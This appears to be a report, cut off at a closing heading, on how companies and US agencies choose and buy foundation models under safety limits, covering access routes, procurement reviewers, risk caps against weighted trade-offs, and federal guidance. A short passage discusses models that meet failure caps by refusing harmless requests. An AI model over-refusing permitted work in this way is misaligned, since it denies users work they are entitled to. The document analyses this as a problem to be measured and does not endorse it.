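# How organizations choose among foundation models when safety and risk limit the choice

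## What is being bought, and who decides

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many products, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Moonshot's Kimi. Almost no organization has the money and computing power to train one, so companies and governments mostly buy or rent models made by others. They have to decide which models carry an acceptable risk for the intended work, and which of those is best. The answers depend on what the organization is buying and who inside it can reject a model.

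The developer is the organization that trained the model. The vendor sells the buyer access to the model, or to a product that runs on it. One company may be both, but the vendor can also be a cloud provider or a reseller that had no part in the training. Some developers keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on machines they or their partners control, while others publish them. Anyone can download and run a model whose weights are published, called an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay secret. Any company with enough hardware can also host an open-weight model and charge for access. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) documents rapid growth in the number of models, developers and hosts, and attributes it largely to open-source entrants.

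### How a model reaches the buyer

The simplest option is a contract with the developer. The buyer's software sends text to the developer's servers through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the buyer pays for the amount of text processed. The buyer can test the answers freely but cannot examine the weights, and most of what it knows about the training comes from the developer's own documents, such as model cards. However, only one company is responsible, and leaving is often easy. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by consumption, and that its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A buyer can therefore do either if it discovers a safety problem. It gives up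 that freedom if it signs one of the multi-year contracts that Anthropic has been trying to move enterprise customers onto, which offer a discount but require a minimum spend and cannot be cancelled by the customer.

An organization that already rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft can instead pick a model from the cloud provider's catalogue. The vendor may differ from one model to the next, so the buyer has to check which company it is contracting with. According to *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, published by Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic itself sells Claude in Amazon's catalogue, under Anthropic's terms, while AWS sells the Qwen models that Alibaba developed. On Amazon's separate marketplace, AWS charges a hosting fee and the model's provider charges a software fee, which may be zero.

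A catalogue makes a model quicker to buy, but the buyer must still decide whether it is fit for the job. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 1,900 models. Microsoft has evaluated the ones it sells directly and supports them under service-level agreements. The vast majority, including Claude, come from partners and the community, and for those Microsoft mostly relies on the providers' own validation. For all models, Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for reading the documentation, choosing a suitable model and putting safeguards in place. Anthropic's terms on Amazon also require the customer to judge whether the outputs suit its use and where a person should review them.

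A reseller adds another company between the buyer and the developer. It may be a consultancy that bundles the model with its own services, or a routing service that forwards each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest. The buyer's contract is with the reseller, which may know little about how the developer trained the model. With a routing service, the buyer may not know which company ran the model on a given request. The buyer also has reason to check that the reseller is allowed to sell access, since Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers to resell it without Anthropic's express approval.

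An organization may also get a model through software it already has. On January 7, 2026, Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models by default in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, for most commercial customers outside the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association. Before that, an administrator who wanted Claude had to opt in and accept Anthropic's separate terms. Now Microsoft's terms apply, Anthropic acts as Microsoft's subprocessor (a subcontractor that handles customer data), and an administrator who objects has to opt out. European and British customers started with the setting off, but Microsoft's notes for administrators explain that a later setting, for Copilot inside Excel, PowerPoint and Word, is on by default for accounts there created after March 25, 2026. Microsoft publishes a list of the AI suppliers that handle customer data, and customers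 can subscribe to notices of changes. Responsibility is fairly clear because the customer has one contract with one large company, but the customer may never have an occasion to compare models.

An organization can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. This option lets the organization inspect the most, because it holds the weights, can freeze the version, and can run any test without sending data outside. But it has almost nobody to hold responsible, because the usual open licences disclaim all warranties. Microsoft offers an option between this and a hosted service, called managed compute, in which the model runs on dedicated virtual machines that the customer pays for in Microsoft's cloud.

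### The stages of a purchase and the people who can stop it

An organization with a formal purchasing process buys a model in much the same stages as any other software. A department states a need, and somebody looks for vendors who could meet it. The organization then issues a request for proposals (RFP), which sets out its requirements and invites vendors to respond in writing. A committee evaluates the responses, and the organization awards a contract. When the contract ends, the organization either renews it or looks for vendors again.

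Buying a model can be slow. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the auditors that a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award, and that approval alone can take up to a year. A model that was new when the department stated its need would be several generations old by the time anyone could use it.

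The best account of how the stages work in practice is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology or innovation departments, and a few in procurement, budgeting or human resources. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past evaluation in which ten employees each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Risk affects the scores in a scheme like that only if one of the criteria covers it. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated once harms appeared in use.

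Several people can stop a purchase. The business owner, the manager whose department wants the model, can withdraw the request or the money. Security staff look at how an attacker might get in or get data out. Privacy staff ask what personal information the vendor will receive and whether the vendor will train on that information, and lawyers look at who pays if something goes wrong. Procurement officers can send a purchase back if it breaks the rules on competition. Some organizations, especially banks, also have a risk department that can refuse a use everyone else has approved.

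In practice, reviewers' power varied a great deal across the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied. Some cities required the IT department to review any technology before purchase, while others treated the review as optional advice. One IT director asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance, and the vendor said it was proprietary. She turned the product down because the AI review was mandatory under city policy and that answer was unacceptable. Reviewers elsewhere raised similar objections but had no authority to act on them, and many of those purchases went ahead. A veto is also of limited use to reviewers who lack the expertise to judge a product. Officials at all five federal agencies that GAO consulted on the difficulties of buying AI said they were short of technical experts, and a team at Veterans Affairs had struggled for that reason to draw up criteria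 for choosing a vendor.

### Why models fit this process badly

Purchasing rules developed around goods with a fixed function. The IT reviewers in the city study typically checked a product's security, its ease of use and set-up, and whether it would work with existing systems. They did not usually ask whether it worked, because ordinary software mostly does what its makers programmed it to do. A foundation model has no fixed function. An employee can use the same subscription to draft a press release and to summarize a child-welfare file, and the risks of the two tasks have very little to do with each other. A review of only the use named in the purchase request therefore misses the risks of other uses. Even the named use can go unexamined. One team bought a chatbot service without ever discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers.

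The product also changes after the contract is signed. Developers retire old models, and Microsoft lets customers set some models to update automatically. Vendors also add AI to products already under contract. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance and found that the vendor had included a chatbot that was not in the stated requirements. One city in the interview study stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others were stuck with unwanted features in software they needed.

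With open-weight models, buyers also cannot tell from the model's name what service they will get. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses request logs and measurements from the last quarter of 2025 to compare hosts that sell access to the same models. Of the 29 hosts in the sample, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices for popular models mostly stayed close to the developer's own, but speed, maximum input length and error handling varied widely. Some hosts served more than a million calls and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them, while other hosts were slow on nearly 5%. The most common errors included failed requests that came back empty but marked as successes, so the customer's software could not tell a failure from an empty answer. The data come from AI Ping, a routing service run by the researchers' company, and the service has an obvious interest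 in showing that hosts differ. The paper does not give the threshold for "slow" or test whether the answers were equally good or equally safe.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared the quality of 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by running the same tests on each. Six of them used reduced numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, and these scored on average 9 points lower on a set of competition mathematics problems than the 13 at full precision. A quick test of general knowledge showed no gap, so a buyer who runs only a short trial could easily miss the difference.

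Safety behaviour can also depend on the host. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which tested how readily models help with malicious code, found that one host persistently refused 123 prompts before they reached gpt-oss-120b. Harmless requests from the same account went through, which ruled out a technical fault. A buyer who tried the model there might mistake the host's filter for caution in the model, and would lose that protection by moving the same weights elsewhere. Safety behaviour can also differ within a single cloud. Microsoft filters the output of most hosted language models by default and lets customers turn the filter off, but customers who run the weights on dedicated machines have to add a filter themselves.

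Customers can't see all of these differences. Hosts choose how much randomness to allow in the answers, which standing instructions to put before the user's text and which software to run the model on. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that they usually document none of these choices. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) raises the further possibilities that a host might serve a lower-precision copy without making that clear, substitute another model, or recognize an auditor's questions and send only those to the real model. A test has to be able to catch these cases, but listing them isn't evidence of how many hosts do them. Still, a buyer who wants its evidence to remain valid has to specify the host, the precision and the settings along with the model.

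### AI that never reaches the procurement office

All of this assumes a formal purchase that someone can examine, but Johnson and colleagues concluded that the cities they studied usually had none. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, they asked each employee to describe an example of an AI purchase and how it differed from an ordinary technology purchase. They then checked these accounts against the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

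The main way around the process was to buy below the cost threshold. Under that sum, which varies by city, an employee can use a government purchasing card without inviting bids. One procurement director explained that the city uses a project's dollar value to judge its risk. This works badly for AI, because a free tool can handle the most sensitive records a city holds. Free chatbots, cheap monthly subscriptions and systems donated by companies or universities all fall under the threshold, and one city's generative AI pilot cost it $5. Cities also use piggyback contracts, in which they adopt an agreement that another government has already negotiated, often without reopening the terms.

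As a result, the people responsible for oversight may not know which AI tools their organization uses. One IT leader said he could see almost none of what departments bought below the threshold. He recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Another interviewee said that, as far as they knew, their city had never bought anything with AI in it, but colleagues knew that it had.

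It is uncertain how common this is. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, the sample leans toward large ones, and nobody counted purchases, so the finding that most AI arrives informally rests on what staff reported. Private companies may differ, though they also have company cards and employees with free accounts. There is little doubt that the informal routes exist, and they bypass safeguards that depend on a formal purchase. Several cities had added questions about training data and testing to their RFPs, and AI clauses to their standard contracts. When someone buys a tool with a purchasing card, neither applies, and the city accepts the vendor's terms of use.

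Even a proper contract can limit what a buyer can require of an AI vendor. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they had used an existing contract to buy an AI planning tool because waiting for a new one would have made them miss their deadlines. The old contract limited the AI terms they could include, and they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

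Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up an AI review separate from procurement. This review can cover free tools as well as paid ones, but only if someone tells the reviewers about them. One city had built the review into a central purchasing system it had used for years, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching whatever came through it. Few of the other cities had such a centralized system, and their IT staff tended to get involved only after a formal solicitation had begun.

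## How a risk limit enters the choice

An organization that reviews every purchase still has to decide how the findings will affect its choice. It can account for risk in five ways, and it could choose different models from the same test results depending on which way it uses.

A gate is a pass-or-fail requirement. The organization rejects any offer that fails it, however cheap or capable, and gives no extra credit for passing by a wide margin. Many gates involve no measurement. For example, the vendor may have to agree not to train on the customer's data.

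A numerical cap is a gate that limits how often a model may fail, for example to no more than 2% of answers. It takes more work than other gates because the buyer has to define a failure, choose the tasks on which to count failures, and justify the limit.

In weighted scoring, evaluators turn risk into points, multiply the points by a weight and add the result to the weighted points for the other criteria. No level of risk disqualifies an offer, and a high enough score for performance can make up for a poor score for safety.

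A buyer can also put a price on expected harm. It estimates what one failure would cost, multiplies that by the number of failures it expects, and subtracts the result from the model's value. This allows the same trade-offs as weighted scoring, but the figures are in money, so the buyer can check them against actual losses. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define the price of an error as what the organization would pay to avoid one. They price delays and unanswered questions the same way, add the cost of running each model, and choose the one with the lowest total.

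Under conditional approval, an organization approves particular uses of a model rather than the model itself. It might allow a model for drafting press releases but forbid it for summarizing child-welfare files. It can set a separate gate or cap for each use.

### One set of measurements, three winners

The capped choice has a standard mathematical form. If U(m) is the usefulness of model m, R(m) its failure rate and α the limit, the buyer's problem is to

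maximize U(m) subject to R(m) ≤ α.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to choose the instructions for a model that screens traffic for safety. Among the instructions that meet the safety level, the method looks for the ones that let the most harmless traffic through. A weighted sum combines the two quantities instead. With a safety score S(m) and a weight w between 0 and 1, the buyer's problem is to

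maximize w × U(m) + (1 − w) × S(m).

Finance uses a similar sum, the mean-risk model, which subtracts a multiple of the risk from the average result. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to choosing foundation models.

Suppose a buyer has tested three models and scores safety as 100 minus ten times the failure percentage. The last column weights usefulness at 0.8 and safety at 0.2.

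| Model | Usefulness | Failure rate | Safety score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4% | 60 | 84 |
| B | 80 | 1% | 90 | 82 |
| C | 70 | 0.5% | 95 | 75 |

Model A has the highest weighted total. A 2% risk limit rules out A, so the choice becomes B, which is more useful than C. A 0.8% limit also rules out B, leaving only C.

The weighted result is also fragile. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals become 81, 83 and 77.5, and B wins. B also wins at the original weights if the safety score falls by 20 points for each percentage point of failures instead of 10, although a committee might regard that as just a choice of scale. The original formula in effect treats one percentage point of failures as equal to 2.5 points of usefulness, so A's three extra percentage points offset only 7.5 points of its 10-point lead in usefulness. Few committees would agree to that trade-off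 if asked directly, because few would know how to judge it.

Putting a price on usefulness and failures lets a buyer compare them. If each point of usefulness is worth $1,000 over 100,000 answers, A's lead over B is worth $10,000 but brings 3,000 extra failures. A is therefore the best choice only if a failure costs less than about $3.33, C only if it costs more than $20, and B in between. A buyer unsure whether a failure costs $5 or $15 can still choose B with some confidence. Zellinger and Thomson recommend this kind of check when prices are uncertain, and note that the same model is often best over a wide range of prices.

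In this example the rule and the threshold matter more than the measurements. If better testing showed that A fails 3% of the time instead of 4%, the same model would still win under the original weights and under both caps. Measured rates are uncertain too, but it is probably a mistake for a buyer to spend far more time refining them than setting the cap.

There is no agreed way to set the threshold. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that lets the user adjust how cautious a model is about the worst outcomes. It calls choosing the setting for a particular deployment a nontrivial calibration problem, and gives no rule for doing so. A buyer can set the threshold based on how much harm it could handle. If a benefits office expects to send 10,000 letters a month and can find and correct 20 wrong ones, its cap is an error rate of 0.2%.

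Zellinger and Thomson show that, under certain mathematical conditions, every set of prices leads to the same choice as some set of caps, and vice versa. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the price for a cap on made-up answers. Its rule for releasing an answer applies a fixed penalty to each violation, and the size of the penalty depends on how tight the cap is. A buyer that refuses on principle to put a price on harm may therefore have set one by choosing a cap.

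The equivalence can fail when a buyer has only a few offers. Suppose B scored 72 on usefulness instead of 80. It would still win under a 2% cap, since C scores 70. But B beats A only if the penalty for failures is more than 6 points of usefulness per percentage point, and C beats B once the penalty exceeds 4. No penalty would select B, so the buyer has to choose between the two methods.

### The model, the deployment and the vendor

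The failure rates in the table measure how models performed on a test, but the buyer faces other risks too. Model risk is the chance that the model gives a bad answer to a given kind of request. Deployment risk is the chance of harm from the whole system the model works in, including the data it can access, the actions it can take and the people who check it. Vendor risk comes from the company that supplies the model, which might lose customer data, withdraw the model or go out of business.

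Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that buyers should compare deployments instead of models. They imagine an assistant that receives three requests: to reword a meeting note, to look up a supplier's current returns policy, and to carry out an action on a customer's account. A mistake in the note wastes a minute of someone's time, while a mistake on the account may be impossible to undo. A single accuracy figure averages the two, so the risk limit has to come from the use. In their scheme, a research assistant can have a moderate failure budget because its users can often check the answers, while a clinical assistant in a hospital needs an extremely low one for severe errors.

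They also show how to build conditional approval into a system. For example, a support assistant may draft the explanation of a refund but cannot issue the refund without a separate check. This restriction is much stronger than a policy that only tells staff what they may use a model for.

Vendor risk needs its own review because failure rates don't measure it. The US Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), for example, directs contracting officers to include supply chain risk as an evaluation factor when they buy information technology for certain designated systems, and to use the department's database of supplier risk assessments in award decisions. A vendor can also suit one buyer but not another with the same technical needs, for instance if the vendor's limits on use rule out what the second buyer plans to do.

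Residual risk is the deployment risk that remains after the buyer applies its own safeguards. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and 1% of them, or 1,000, fail. A filter that catches 90% of the failures leaves 100, a residual failure rate of 0.1%.

The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between models. Over 100,000 answers, model A fails 4,000 times, and 400 failures remain after the filter. Model C fails 500 times without a filter. A cap of 0.45% would exclude C on its own but admit A with the filter. A buyer has to state whether its cap applies before or after safeguards and compare all offers on the same basis.

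Estimates of how many failures remain after filtering can easily be too optimistic. The 90% catch rate may come from tests on another model whose failures were easier to spot. If the filter catches only half of A's failures, 2,000 get through. A second filter with the same catch rate would cut 100 failures to 10 only if it caught 90% of what the first one missed, and two filters that look for the same signs tend to miss the same cases. Filters also block good answers. If this one blocks 2% of the 99,000 good answers from the model with a 1% failure rate, the organization loses 1,980 good answers to prevent 900 failures. Abbas and colleagues add that a system short of computing capacity may switch off a checking step under heavy load, so a safeguard that worked in the trial may not run at busy times.

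### The two federal methods

US federal agencies have their own versions of the gate and the trade-off, and the rules for both are changing. The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), its main rulebook for purchasing. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that nearly all agencies have adopted interim texts. The government published the formal proposal for Part 15, which covers negotiated purchases, on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. There is no date for a final rule. Defense contracting officers have used the interim Part 15 since March 16, 2026.

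The method closest to a pure gate is lowest price technically acceptable. Under the interim text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, the agency sets minimum requirements, awards the contract to the cheapest proposal that meets them, and may not trade price against quality. This differs from the capped choice, in which the buyer picks the most useful model under the limit. If B and C both meet a 2% cap and a minimum usefulness of 65, the contract goes to the cheaper one, regardless of B's ten-point lead in usefulness.

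Under the tradeoff approach, often called best value, an agency can choose a more expensive proposal if the expected benefits merit the extra cost. The request for proposals must state every factor that will affect the award and its relative importance. It must also state whether all the factors other than price, combined, are significantly more important than price, about equal to it, or significantly less important. These rules don't require numerical weights, so an agency can follow them without working out how many failures it would accept for a better product.

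Two definitions in the interim text determine how a risk counts. An offer has a deficiency if any part of it fails to meet a material requirement in the request for proposals. A weakness is a flaw that makes unsuccessful performance of the contract more likely. A deficiency is much like failing a pass/fail test, and a weakness is more like losing points. If an agency makes a failure rate of at most 2% a material requirement, a model that fails 4% of the time has a deficiency. If the agency only lists safety among its evaluation factors, the same failure rate is at most a weakness. Because a weakness is defined by its effect on contract performance, an agency worried about harm to the public would do well to address that harm in its requirements.

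The rules discourage agencies from using the lowest-price method for anything like a foundation model. Civilian agencies may use it only if they can describe their minimum requirements comprehensively and would gain little or nothing from a proposal that exceeds them. They must also avoid it as far as practicable when they are mainly buying information technology services, which seems to include most access to a hosted model. The Defense Department's rules are stricter. They generally reserve the method for goods that are expendable, nontechnical or short-lived, and ban it for protective equipment and critical aircraft parts whose failure could cause combat casualties. In those cases it is worth paying more for a product safer than the minimum, and the lowest-price method doesn't allow that.

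Similarly, the older codified wording of *Subpart 15.1* of the FAR allows price to dominate when the requirement is clear and the risk of unsuccessful performance is minimal. As that risk grows, it allows technical merit and past performance to count for more.

The interim text allows an agency to combine methods. For example, it can make a few safety requirements pass/fail and run a tradeoff among the proposals that meet them. The text also allows an agency to rank proposals on quality alone and award the contract to the top one if its price is fair and reasonable. With a mandatory failure limit added, this second method comes close to maximizing usefulness under a cap.

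### Cases that strain the rules

Under a cap of 0.3%, models A, B and C all fail. A weighted sum, by contrast, always produces a winner, even if every candidate is unacceptable, so a buyer that uses one should include buying nothing as a candidate. If no model meets the cap, the buyer can buy nothing, approve a narrower use, or add safeguards and apply the cap to the rate that remains. With the 90% filter, B's rate falls to 0.1% and A's to 0.4%, so B wins. The buyer can also raise the cap, but it should do so openly and let every vendor compete again, since a vendor that stayed out because of the old cap might have won under the new one.

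Before deciding not to use a model, the buyer should check how often its current process fails, since staff make mistakes too. Zellinger and Thomson cite an estimate that 1 in 20 American adults experiences a diagnostic error each year, with no AI involved. If the current process can't meet the risk cap either, using the cap only to reject replacements protects nobody. The buyer may still have reasons to set a stricter limit for a model than for people, because one model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases and it may be harder to hold anyone responsible.

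A low failure rate can also come from refusing too much. A model that refuses every request never gives a bad answer, so it passes any cap. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, refuses 500 and gets 10 of the others wrong. Its failure rate is 1% of requests but 2% of answers, so it meets a 1.5% cap only if the buyer counts refused requests in the total. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* applies its limit to the answers users receive, which stops a system from lowering its rate just by refusing harmless requests.

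A buyer who counts failures per answer could still choose an unhelpful model, so refusals have to reduce the usefulness score. Abbas and colleagues give unfinished requests no value, and show why a buyer should not rank systems by value per dollar. In their invented example, each correct result is worth a dollar. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at a cent per request, and another completes 90% at ten cents. The first delivers 20 times its cost and the second 9 times. But an operator would care about earnings after costs, which are 19 cents per request for the first and 80 cents for the second. A buyer can also require a minimum completion rate, or put a price on each refusal as Zellinger and Thomson do. If it does neither, it may choose a model so cautious that employees go back to their free chatbots, which nobody has reviewed.

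The hardest case is a risk that falls on people outside the organization. Zellinger and Thomson's price of error covers only what the deploying organization would pay. In their medical example, they start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and combine estimates of how often doctors face claims, how often they make mistakes and how many claims involve a real mistake. These estimates imply that about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which puts the price at about $333 per diagnostic error, although the paper also gives a rounder figure of $1,000. The price therefore includes compensation for one patient but not any harm to the other 1,499, unless that harm damages the hospital in some other way.

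A hospital could add patients' losses to a model's price, but it would be estimating costs it doesn't pay. It could instead cap the failure rate, which doesn't require putting a price on an injury, but the people at risk usually have no say in where the cap is set. An average can also hide who bears the harm. If a model fails 0.5% of the time for nine-tenths of the public and 5.5% of the time for the rest, its overall rate of 1% passes a 2% cap. A buyer that wants to protect the smaller group has to apply the cap to each group separately. Regulators and courts can force a buyer to count harm to outsiders. Otherwise, the buyer will count that harm only if someone with a veto over the decision chooses to consider it.

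### The case for gates and the case for trade-offs

The main argument for gates is that some harms should not be traded for other benefits. Abbas and colleagues separate failures that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from those that people can only rank by severity, such as a serious clinical mistake. Adding a severity score to an amount of money gives a number with no meaningful unit, so they leave severe harms out of the total and cap the probability of each one.

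Gates also help an organization keep to its own decisions. A committee that has just watched an impressive demonstration will be tempted to give safety a little less weight than it had planned. In the city study, the review was mandatory, so the IT director could turn down a vendor that would not share performance data. If the refusal had only lowered the vendor's score by a few points, a good product or a low price could have made up the difference.

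Defenders of trade-offs reply that a fixed limit can treat nearly identical models very differently. A 2% limit rejects a model that fails 2.1% of the time but accepts one that fails 1.9% of the time, though the two may be impossible to tell apart in a test of ordinary size. Vendors also have no reason to improve once they are under the limit. And setting a limit still requires valuing harm, since whoever chose 2% over 1% decided, perhaps without noticing, that the extra failures were worth accepting.

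An advantage of trade-offs is that they use all the evidence and reward every improvement. They can also favour the more reliable model when a buyer might expect them to favour the less reliable one. Zellinger and Thomson compared six models on difficult mathematics questions. When delay was ignored, the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length and cost more to run, were the better buy once an error cost more than one cent. When delay was priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. Wrong answers to mathematics questions are a poor stand-in for harm to people, but the result suggests that a buyer who compares only running costs will often choose a model that makes too many mistakes.

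A trade-off is only as reliable as the costs assigned to each kind of failure, and buyers usually know least about the rare, severe failures that matter most. Misjudging the cost of a wrongful arrest can decide the whole comparison, while misjudging the cost of a mistyped address hardly affects it. A vendor or a department eager to adopt a model can always defend a lower estimate for the severe failure.

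Abbas and colleagues propose capping the few harms that nobody can credibly price, then comparing the net value of the systems that stay within those caps. This is probably the best arrangement. It addresses the complaint that gates give no credit for extra safety, because fewer ordinary failures still raise a system's net value. But someone has to decide which harms to cap, and every reviewer will have a candidate. An organization that turns every candidate into a gate may find that no offer passes, and will then be under pressure to waive gates one at a time after the bids are in.

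## What official rules and guidance tell buyers to ask for

Governments give public agencies lists of things to request from AI vendors, and financial supervisors do much the same for banks. A rule can require a test result, a document such as the developer's description of its model, or a threshold that the model has to meet. Only a threshold limits risk directly, since an agency can collect every document on its list and still buy the model that fails most often.

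### The federal memo on language models

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, turned the order into instructions for buyers in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo covers any large language model that an executive agency buys for any purpose, including models built into other software. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable.

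The models must follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of an ideology. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

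An agency can partly check whether a model meets the first principle by asking it questions with known answers. Neutrality is harder to test because evaluators may disagree about which answers are neutral. The ban on built-in judgments also covers only what developers do on purpose, while training data can slant answers unintentionally. This may be why OMB asks much more about what the developer did than about how often the model goes wrong.

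Every solicitation for a language model has to request four things:

- The acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product.
- A model, system or data card. These often summarize the training, the risks the developer found, what it did about them, and benchmark scores. OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds.
- Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
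- A way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

Large developers already publish most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. The agency may get some test results, because cards often contain them, but OMB does not say which tests a card must report.

An agency that needs more assurance for a particular use, such as a chatbot for the public, can make enhanced requests. It can ask what the developer did in training to keep answers factual, what standing instructions the model receives, and what kinds of output its filters block. It can also ask about red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs), any development outside the United States, and changes made to satisfy another government's regulations. It can request the methods and results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political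 topics, and accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. It can ask what controls it will have, such as adding its own instructions or making the model cite sources. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask it to disclose any filters, instructions or further training it added.

That last request could reveal a host's filter like the one in *Code as a Weapon*. But the request is optional, so an agency that asks only for the required minimum may never learn about such a filter.

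The memo is also narrow. OMB wants the enhanced requests to focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles. A question about safety filters therefore covers only whether they slant the answers, and an agency could get a full reply without learning whether they stop anything dangerous. M-26-04 does not tell agencies to ask how readily a model helps with a cyberattack, how well it protects personal data, or what it might do when it can act on its own. A model card may cover these subjects, but OMB lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly in evaluating offers only if the solicitation includes a relevant evaluation factor.

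OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that would force a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This barely limits how agencies can check the two principles, since they can look for slant by questioning the model. It is more limiting for risks that questioning may miss, because some methods of looking for hidden behaviour need the weights.

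Agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, and OMB accepts that these companies may know less than the developer. OMB tells agencies to take this into account when applying the memo, so an agency could accept less documentation from these vendors. The requirements do not cover models acquired under a free, open-source licence, although agencies should set up their own checks before using one. An agency that downloads such a model therefore need not collect the documents it would have to request if it paid a company to host the same weights.

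The contract terms became compulsory for solicitations issued after December 11, 2025. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts before using an option to extend. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

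OMB says agencies should identify these requests as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This is a gate in the previous section's terms, but a vendor passes it by supplying information and agreeing to fix problems, and no rate of false or slanted answers disqualifies a model.

### The Energy Department's instructions

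Agencies can add their own instructions for buyers. The Department of Energy's acquisition letter of May 8, 2026, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells contracting officers (the officials who sign government contracts) what to do at each stage of a purchase.

The contracting officer first records whether the purchase includes AI. If it does, the office requesting the product completes an AI impact assessment before the solicitation goes out or, under simplified purchasing rules, before the award. The assessment classifies the system as low, moderate or high impact and covers civil rights, privacy, cybersecurity, data quality, bias testing, human oversight and monitoring. Before the award, a high-impact system needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, approval from its cybersecurity staff, a legal review and, where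 applicable, a privacy review. Many of the city reviewers Johnson and colleagues interviewed had no comparable power to stop a purchase.

The solicitation should then state the intended use and its limits, and set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance. Vendors have to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, along with documentation of the model, its data and its security. The department also wants evaluation criteria that address responsible AI and the vendor's ability to reduce risk. A contracting officer who follows these instructions will reject models that miss the accuracy threshold, then weigh safety against other criteria when comparing the rest. The letter doesn't give a figure for the threshold or a method for choosing one.

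The system must be validated for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before anyone uses it. An attached contract clause continues some of these duties after the award. The contractor must recheck compliance every year or as the government specifies, and give advance written notice of material changes likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the outputs. If the contractor does not fix a violation in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

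The clause is unclear about who designs the bias tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A contractor who supplies the questions can prepare the model for them, so the department would do better to write its own and keep them secret from the contractor.

The letter also covers less than M-26-04. It applies only where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying, and it suggests that products such as Word and Excel may be exempt because AI is a minor element in them. M-26-04 has neither limit and expressly requires agencies to ask about models inside other software. The department could therefore end up not reviewing a model that arrives through an office suite, as Claude did for many of Microsoft's customers. The letter also does not yet cover purchases under the management and operating contracts through which companies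 and universities run most of the department's laboratories, though the department says that guidance for those will follow.

The Pentagon's approach is more flexible. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of October 20, 2026 with three templates. The office buying the model uses one to select its transparency requirements, another lists the documents for vendors to submit, and the third provides contract language. Military buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, but they must comply with the White House's directives. The wording already differs between agencies. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration's October 2026 clause has mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles".

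### The two memos of April 2025

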